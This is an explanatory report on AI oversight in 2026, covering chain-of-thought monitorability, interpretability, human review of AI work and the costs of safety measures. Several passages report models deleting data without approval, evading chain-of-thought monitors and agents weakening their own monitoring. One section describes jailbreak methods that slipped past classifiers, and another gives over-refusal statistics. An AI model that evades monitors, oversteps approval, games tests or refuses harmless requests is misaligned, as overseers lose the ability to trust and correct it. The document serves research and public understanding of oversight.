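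OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating tool responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, and Sol received 73. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model wrote that it suspected a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the suspicions the models wrote down do not explain the improvement.

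Unwritten suspicion might explain some of it. The monitor that assigned the flags also relied on the chain of thought, and Astra's reasoning tends to contain less evidence than Sol's, so the monitor may have missed some misbehaviour. But people can see many serious acts, such as deleting data, without reading the reasoning.

### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a new but fragile opportunity for safety. The paper has about 40 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

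Most language models write one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, information passes up through a stack of layers. A result from the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes something down and reads it back. Suppose a model has 100 layers and a problem needs 1,000 steps, each using the result of the one before. If each layer does one step, the model needs at least ten passes through the layers and has to write something between them. People can usually read what it writes, because the model learned to write from human text.

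So models must write out some of their reasoning on hard problems. They tend to do so on easier ones too, but Korbak and colleagues consider this less dependable. Misbehaving models have often stated their plans in phrases such as "Let's hack". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn (2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*) that reading the agents' reasoning was also one of the only ways to work out what had happened in the Hugging Face attack.

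A model's written reasoning may still omit what decided its answer. In April 2025 Anthropic researchers gave two models hints for test questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, Exame reports. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because a hint can influence the written steps even if the model never mentions it, as Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026.

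A plausible explanation can also mislead a monitor. In a security simulation by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of them, but it missed 51% when it also received the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card doesn't state how many records this comparison covered or why the monitor did worse. Both models belong to the same family and may share blind spots, so a different monitor might have done better.

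### How monitorability has changed

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to score the legibility and coverage of models' reasoning. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether it includes everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several frontier models scored highly on difficult problems in October 2025, but the researchers did not design the method to test models that deliberately hide their reasoning.

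*Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, measures how well monitors detect particular behaviour. A monitor's score is the share of cases with the behaviour that it catches, multiplied by the share of cases without the behaviour that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing. From these measurements, OpenAI concluded in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

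In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported another encouraging result. Researchers gave models a problem and an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to use only lower-case letters, which the models struggled to follow. A model that can't follow such an instruction probably can't disguise its plans either. Six months later, Astra followed these instructions in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

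OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought, mainly because it wrote less and often left out evidence that a monitor needed. Most of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of the same length. When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded, but it did not seem able to hide reasoning that it needed to write down to complete a task.

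That limit is less reassuring because Astra needs to write down less of its reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but actions don't always reveal intentions. For example, if a model does badly in a safety experiment, its actions may not show whether it was trying to do well.

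OpenAI released Astra because its alignment tests had improved, so the decision relied heavily on tests that the model often recognised as tests. The company also promised not to accept a further loss of monitorability beyond a limit, which it did not quantify, unless it found new ways to show that alignment carries over to unfamiliar situations. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was later better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read the chain of thought.

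In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues studied two warning signs that a model may be hard to monitor in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*: how much it can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Some design changes and better text prediction after pre-training increased what models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they wrote. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor, but call both signs imperfect. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some of the tests.

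AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) also found that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. Losing these properties would affect audits before release and investigations after incidents as well as live monitoring. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, considers all three, drawing on 25 expert interviews. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job within a year. Recent results support the direction of that forecast, but they come from too few generations of models to support a date.

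### Looking inside the model

Interpretability offers evidence that does not depend on a model's written output. As a model runs, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that accompany a particular concept, such as a false statement. They can then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes, which is better evidence of a cause than correlation alone.

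Tracing a model's internal computation can reveal things that the model's own account leaves out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

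Interpretability can also help check behavioural tests. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising artificial situations, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei set Anthropic the goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Marks and colleagues had given some grounds for hope in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed. But the successful teams also used the training data and the model's behaviour, so their success can't be attributed to interpretability alone. They also knew there was something to find.

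Korbak and colleagues wrote later in 2025 that reliable tools for overseeing agents would need further breakthroughs. At OpenAI, interpretability still did not have the role that Amodei wanted for it in late 2026. *How we measure alignment* describes three main approaches: fixed tests, observation of real use and auditing agents. OpenAI was investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the chain of thought. In November 2026, Amodei still considered developers' ability to look inside a model one of the factors that decide whether they lose control of it.

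Reliable detection is also hard to achieve when serious problems are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of deceptive actions and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 100 of a million actions are deceptive, it will flag 99 of those and about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in 100 will be correct. The detector may still help people choose which actions to examine, but it isn't enough on its own to determine which model is deceptive.

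Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a large model may be too complex to explain fully in an account short enough for people to understand. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued the same year that interpretability will not reliably detect deceptive AI, because researchers can't be sure they have found everything important. He still favours using it alongside other methods.

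These objections don't rule out Amodei's goal, since detecting most problems doesn't require a full explanation. However, it is hard to verify that the goal has been met. Researchers can plant 50 faults in models and count how many a team finds, but that doesn't show how many unforeseen kinds of fault the team would miss.

### When better performance makes reasoning harder to read

Astra's design shows how a gain in performance can conflict with monitorability. OpenAI used recurrent depth in part of the model, which means that information goes through some layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. If half of the 100 layers in the earlier example ran four times, the model could do 250 steps before writing, and the 1,000-step problem would need at least four passes instead of ten.

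Kahn reports studies in which models of this kind matched the performance of ordinary ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Others worried less about Astra than about competitors that might copy the method and take it further.

Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the method to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to design. OpenAI is "quite confident" that design changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That answers only part of the criticism, because critics also feared that design changes would help models reason without writing, and the November study, which Pachocki co-wrote, found that some do.

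Training can create the same conflict even when the model's design doesn't change. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning readable, so Korbak and colleagues warn that it may drift away from ordinary language. Rewarding reasoning that looks good may instead teach the model to write acceptable reasoning while reaching its answers in some other way.

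### Choices for a developer

A developer can pay more for readable reasoning. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor. If the larger model costs three times as much per token but needs 1,000 tokens for a task, while the smaller one needs 4,000, the smaller model costs a third more and may take longer. That may be worthwhile for an agent with access to a company's servers but not for a chatbot that suggests recipes.

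Keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought during training takes fewer resources. The developer still reads the reasoning but doesn't reward or punish it, so training puts less pressure on the model to hide anything. However, the developer can't use training to correct bad reasoning directly. Korbak and colleagues accept that a small loss of monitorability might be justified if supervising the reasoning made a model much better aligned. Some pressure remains even when graders can't see the reasoning, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answers, and training the answers can change the reasoning.

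The rule is also easy to break by mistake. OpenAI once accidentally graded chains of thought, then investigated and concluded that this probably hadn't damaged monitorability much. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. Developers therefore need automatic checks on what their graders can see, as well as a policy.

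Rejecting a design altogether is the biggest sacrifice if it means giving up a saving of 50% or more. It makes most sense when the design would remove most of the written reasoning, because adopting it would be hard to reverse once products and later models were built on it. The case for rejection is weaker when the use is limited and barely affects readability. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers document such decisions and consider going back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide technical standard.

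Further training may recover some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an added training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. The paper measures this by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a model is equally likely to refuse or comply, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning lets the reader predict the outcome with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied about 0.53 bits.

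The researchers deliberately made the reasoning of three kinds of model harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The method does not train against a monitor, so it does not directly reward a model for fooling one. But reasoning that states a decision and gives a false motive also predicts the output well, so a high score would not prove that the explanation is true.

### What a developer could claim at the end of 2026

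A developer could claim to know how often its model showed particular faults in particular tests, and whether the model did better than the previous one. It could also claim that some monitors work well under known conditions. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra almost never escaped detection by a specialised monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions.

In October, OpenAI admitted that it had no "satisfying explanation" for why two of its agents had weakened monitoring during routine work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

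The developer also could not say that the chain of thought would reveal every serious danger. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), to support that claim the developer would have to both keep the reasoning readable (or train another model to translate it) and show that the model could not cause a catastrophe without written reasoning. The second condition gets harder to meet as models do more without written reasoning, which matters for any rule that requires monitorability before a developer builds a stronger model.

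In an honest release statement, a developer might therefore report that its model broke a certain rule in 10 of 10,000 test runs, that in half of them the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested, and that the developer doesn't know how often the model will break the rule in real use.

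## Keeping people in charge of work done by AI

If a developer doesn't know how often its model will break a rule in real use, it needs people who can notice violations and correct them. This gets harder as AI does more of the work, because agents can produce changes faster than anyone can read them.

### Four forms of oversight

Suppose a housing association uses an AI agent to order 400 repairs a day and pay the contractors. Staff could approve every order, watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, check some of the orders the next day, or give the agent a budget and rules and leave it to work.

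| Form of oversight | What the overseer must know | How much work it allows | What the overseer tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Whether this repair is needed and fairly priced | About 240 orders a day per person, at two minutes each | Faulty orders that look routine, once approving becomes a habit |
| Supervising with power to intervene | What normal work looks like, and how to stop the agent safely | As many orders as one person can follow on a screen | Mistakes that happen too fast to stop or build up too slowly to notice |
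| Reviewing samples afterwards | How to tell from the records why the agent placed an order | Almost any number, though people see only a few | Rare faults, and harm that nobody can undo |
| Setting goals and limits | What could go wrong, before it does | Almost any number | Harm that stays within the rules |

If one order in 100 is faulty and a clerk checks 20 a day, there is about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that all 20 are sound. After 20 working days the clerk will almost certainly have found a faulty order, but by then the association will have paid for about 80 of them. Rules can also fail, because an agent that must ask before spending more than £500 can split a £900 repair into two orders of £450.

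The association can combine these forms. For example, it might have a person approve every order to cut off a gas supply but check only a sample of the orders for new taps.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too readily. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some students had a computer aid that alerted them to events, while others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to give an alert, the students using it noticed 59% of the events, compared with 97% for students without it.

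Experts make similar mistakes. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Wrong suggestions are probably much rarer in a real clinic, which might make doctors even less alert to them.

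Relying on AI can also leave people less able to check its work. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant scored 50% on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67% for the others. The study covered one short task, so it is weak evidence about how relying on AI affects experienced engineers over several years.

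The legal scholar Ben Green drew a broader conclusion from such evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. Worse, he argued, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and to blame low-ranking officials when something goes wrong. He would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the job, and that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it.

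This is a good argument against assuming that oversight works, but not for removing the overseer. The experienced radiologists still corrected wrong suggestions close to half the time. The conditions of the job also matter. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 finding by Mosier and colleagues that people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and showed less automation bias.

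An organisation can test how well its overseers catch errors by planting some and counting how many they find. Airports do this by adding fake weapons to the X-ray images that security staff examine. If an overseer approves 500 orders in a row, the work may be excellent or the overseer may have stopped reading, and the organisation can only find out which by running such a test.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

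The European Union requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, the company that provides such a system must design it so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of people's tendency to rely too much on automated output. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

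These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 partly addresses Green's criticism, because it requires effective oversight, not just a person's presence. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that the article does not specify how well the overseer must understand the system. A recruiter might have a manual, a training certificate and a stop button, but only 30 seconds for each application. To show that this oversight was ineffective, a regulator would need evidence of what the recruiter missed.

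The article also barely applies to AI that helps build AI. The Act does not list writing training code as a high-risk use, and it largely exempts research and development done before a product reaches the market.

### When review becomes the bottleneck

The best evidence of what happens to oversight when output rises comes from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually checks before it takes effect.

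By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company had also grown, so the total number of pull requests had increased 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers had increased only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to check.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
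| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the total tripled and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled.

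None of this produced an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. This could mean that much of the human review had been unnecessary, but He and colleagues note that their measures don't capture undiscovered security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. They also studied only one company, where developers had unlimited AI tools and chose when to start using them. Their main estimate is that AI itself multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, with the rest of the increase due to changes across the whole company.

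Open-source software, which anyone can inspect and help write, shows a similar pattern. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members of the project, although they would be expected to need more scrutiny. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. Accounts that run many AI agents received far fewer comments per line still.

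### What a firm can do when output doubles

Suppose a firm's output doubles to 40 changes a day, but its one reviewer can carefully check only 20. One change in 20 has a serious fault, and a careful check catches 80% of these faults. The firm could hire a second reviewer, check a random half of the changes, or limit output to 20. If it does none of these, the reviewer will probably rush. The table uses an assumed catch rate of 50% for rushed checks.

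| Response | Changes a day | Faults that get through each day |
|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | 20 | 0.2 |
| Add a reviewer | 40 | 0.4 |
| Check a random half | 40 | 1.2 |
| Slow down to 20 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Rush through all 40 | 40 | 1.0 |

When the number of changes doubles, adding a reviewer keeps the proportion of faulty changes that get through the same, but their number still doubles. A new reviewer may also need months to learn the code. Checking only a random half of the changes instead lets through six times as many faults as before, almost all of them in changes that nobody read.

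The firm can let fewer faults through by checking the work it expects to be riskiest. If it predicts risk well enough for the checked half to contain four fifths of the faults, about 0.7 a day get through instead of 1.2. Slowing down looks wasteful if the worst fault is a misplaced button on a web page, but much more worthwhile if a fault could corrupt the training of an AI model, because the developer may have to train the model again or may never find the problem.

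### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

The same bottleneck has appeared in AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. In September 2026, the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track this, including the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does.

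The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and worked at AL3 or above on more than 90%. Anthropic had found no area of its research at AL5.

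Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. The company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A Claude model may overrate work that another Claude model describes confidently. The records also leave out whatever staff didn't write down, such as a conversation in which a researcher rejected Claude's plan and proposed another. A company also has reasons to prefer certain results, since a high score may impress investors and a low one may reassure regulators.

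In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a survey of employees about their use of AI provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was too small and the questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure oversight. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can supervise, correct and approve work at the "leads" level without understanding it. The 26% would be the same whether supervisors read all the work carefully or approved it without reading it.

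### How much of the agents' work people see

Anthropic published separate figures on oversight, which Mint reports. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system examined records of the agents' work afterwards, flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

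Business Today adds that the second system flagged one or two records in every 1,000. That implies 50 to 100 million records a week, of which people saw about one in a million or fewer through this route. Staff also see some of the agents' work in their own jobs, so they read more than this figure suggests. But people clearly cannot approve each action at this scale. They set the limits, automated monitors apply them, and people review a tiny selection of cases.

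A block rate of one in 47,000 could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor rarely catches them when they do. Anthropic could find out which by planting bad actions, as airports test their screeners with fake weapons. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar test proposed by Chan and colleagues, in which a company tells an AI system to sabotage experiments and sees whether the company's usual oversight catches the sabotage.

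### What an outside check added

Outsiders can correct some of the weaknesses of self-rating if the company lets them see enough. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is rough, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

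METR also examined Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's. Embedded evaluators would have the same difficulty if a company could remove their best evidence from what they publish.

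### Letting AI help people oversee AI

If people can't read everything, AI can help by finding faults, summarising long records and choosing what needs attention. There is some evidence that this works. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. People who used it wrote more complete criticisms than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary faults than the model did by itself.

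But human review can become a formality if the person stops forming a separate opinion. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of faults. If a person reads the same changes and finds half of the missed faults, only 5% get through. If the person approves whatever the AI reviewer has passed, 10% still get through, although the company's records show two checks. The true figure may be much higher than 10% if the AI reviewer shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, and nobody would be able to tell.

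Some researchers say they already follow the work less closely. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," and said that he and his colleagues increasingly depended on models even to see what was happening. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that AI may produce more work than people can oversee long before any single piece is too difficult for an expert to understand.

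Their remedy is the comprehension audit, which resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and question the people responsible for it, who could not use AI during the meeting. Someone on the team would have to thoroughly understand the design, how it works in practice and how the team produced it. If nobody did, work on it would stop until somebody did. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases.

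Auditors could check a random sample of the work instead of all of it. If a team fails to understand a fifth of its work, ten randomly chosen audits have an 89% chance of finding at least one piece it doesn't understand. They would have only a 5% chance of finding a problem that affects one piece in 200, so audits are better at detecting a general loss of understanding than a single act of sabotage.

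No company has yet shown that comprehension audits work. The auditors would have to be nearly as expert as the researchers, and the meetings would take time from the people a company can least spare. Bodkin and colleagues also do not expect a team to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can reliably do that. A team that knew exactly how it had trained a model could therefore pass even if it understood very little about the training's effects.

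Still, audits would provide some way to check a promise that is otherwise hard to test. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models on its own "without meaningful human supervision or understanding". A waiting period before a new model may do research gives people time to understand it, and an audit checks whether they have used the time to do so.

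## Counting what safety measures cost in performance, money and time

Audits, monitors and waiting periods all use resources that a developer could have used elsewhere. A safety measure can make a model worse at ordinary tasks, increase the computing needed for each answer, make the model refuse harmless requests, or delay its release. People call all of these effects the alignment tax, although they have different causes and affect different people.

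### Weaker performance on ordinary tasks

Several research groups have measured how much reasoning ability a model loses during safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines this "safety tax" as the drop in the model's reasoning score, or zero if the score does not fall. A fall from 70% to 66% is a tax of four points, and a rise from 70% to 72% is a tax of zero.

Huang and colleagues named the effect in *Safety Tax* (2025). They further trained an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on one of two sets of safety examples. Answers in the first set include long reasoning before dealing with a dangerous request, while those in the second contain only one short thought and a refusal. They tested reasoning on competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

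| Training | Average score on three reasoning tests | Dangerous requests that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning, then long safe answers | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Reasoning, then short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Making this model almost completely safe cut its reasoning score by about half. But any extra training on a narrow set of examples can make a model forget other things, and the definition in *SAVeR²* attributes the whole drop to safety. A fairer test would train a second copy of the model on the same amount of harmless text and compare the two.

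The tax also depends on the method. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, of the remedies Lin and colleagues tried, the best was model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions. Another group freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning and trains the rest, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). The survey concludes that such methods reduce the tax but leave a slight loss. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Zhang and colleagues got a better trade-off from safety examples with shorter reasoning, although the table might suggest that short refusals are responsible for the tax.

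These experiments show the effect of adding a simple safety stage to a finished open model. Frontier developers use far more varied training, and they rarely publish scores from before and after it. One encouraging but old exception is OpenAI's 2023 report that GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before training on human feedback and 74.0% afterwards. That training also taught the model to be helpful, so the result does not isolate the effect of safety training on performance.

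### Extra computing for every answer

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much extra computing safety measures need. The figures are for its classifiers, smaller models that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that work on most dangerous questions in a field. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier read the user's request and another read the answer. Together they added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

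*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around that design. Attackers could scatter a dangerous question through a computer program for the model to reassemble, or ask the model to phrase its answer as a riddle that looked innocent without the question. The researchers therefore built a classifier that reads each answer together with its question. The new classifier cost about 50% more than the earlier pair.

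They then reduced the compute it needed by checking in two stages. A small classifier reads every conversation and passes about 10% to a larger one, which takes three times as much compute to run. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit per conversation, the two stages use 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units on average. Newer models and better engineering reduced this further. In the last version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to activations the main model has already computed, so it needs almost no extra compute.

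| System | Estimated extra computing | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 24% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading both together | 36% | 8.9 |
| Two stages | 7% | 8.8 |
| Two stages with probes | 1% | Fewest of the four |

The percentages below the first row are estimates based on the original 23.7% and the relative costs that Cunningham and colleagues report. The true figures may differ because the systems protected different Claude models. The jailbreak rates are also uncertain because testers found only two serious jailbreaks in 226,000 attempts on the single classifier. At the first system's rate, they would have found about four on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance.

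Such uncertainties are much too small to explain the drop in cost, but all the researchers work at Anthropic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the paid testing programme had broken the two-stage version, though only with considerable effort and automated tools.

Jailbreaks can also reduce the performance attackers get from a model. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on hard science questions, but 49% when the researchers used one disguising technique and 32.3% with another. A jailbreak that gets past the filter may therefore produce worse instructions. But the loss varies by technique, so attackers may find a disguise that reduces performance only slightly.

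The 1% overhead of these classifiers, which screen conversations for one kind of misuse, doesn't generalize to other safety measures. OpenAI's newer checks on its models add about 20%.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests, was an obvious fault of some early chatbots. In a 2023 test, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

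Real conversations are a better guide to how often ordinary users meet unnecessary refusals than questions designed to trip up a model. Anthropic tested its first classifiers on 5,000 real conversations chosen at random, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues later ran their final system on live traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. That is a fall from about 3,800 to 500 per million conversations, although the two measures are not identical. Some of the flagged conversations may have been dangerous, so the number of harmless ones flagged is probably below 500.

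A system that rarely interrupts users on average can still interrupt a few of them often. If 1% of those million conversations come from biologists, and they receive half of the 500 flags, the system interrupts 2.5% of their conversations and only about 0.025% of everyone else's. A vaccine researcher interrupted that often might switch to another company's model. A developer could find such problems by reporting refusals by profession or subject, and could give verified researchers a less restrictive version.

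### What a delay costs

In February 2025, Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for almost a week of testing because staff feared it could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the decision painful given the pressure from competitors, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Longer delays followed in 2026. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved its next training run from November to January. Amodei described the result as "costly delays", according to Scripps News.

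Anthropic's prospectus helps explain why delay is expensive. More than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Most customers pay for what they use (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*), and many could cut their spending at any time (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*).

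If a model were late, most of Anthropic's customers would keep using the previous one. The company would lose the extra they would have spent on the new model, plus the business of anyone who left for a rival. The prospectus figure of 80% of revenue is therefore a generous upper limit on the loss rather than an estimate of it.

Delay can also waste money. Muppidi and Hirsch note that Anthropic buys computing power under contracts it cannot cancel, so it must pay even for chips it doesn't use. Its computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $340 million a week, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If a six-week delay left a tenth of that capacity idle, it would waste about $200 million. The company can avoid most of that waste by giving the chips to customers or safety researchers.

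Neither company has published a figure for what its delays cost. OpenAI wrote that its September pause did real harm to its competitive position, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Nobody outside the companies has checked these claims, and both companies benefit from looking willing to make sacrifices.

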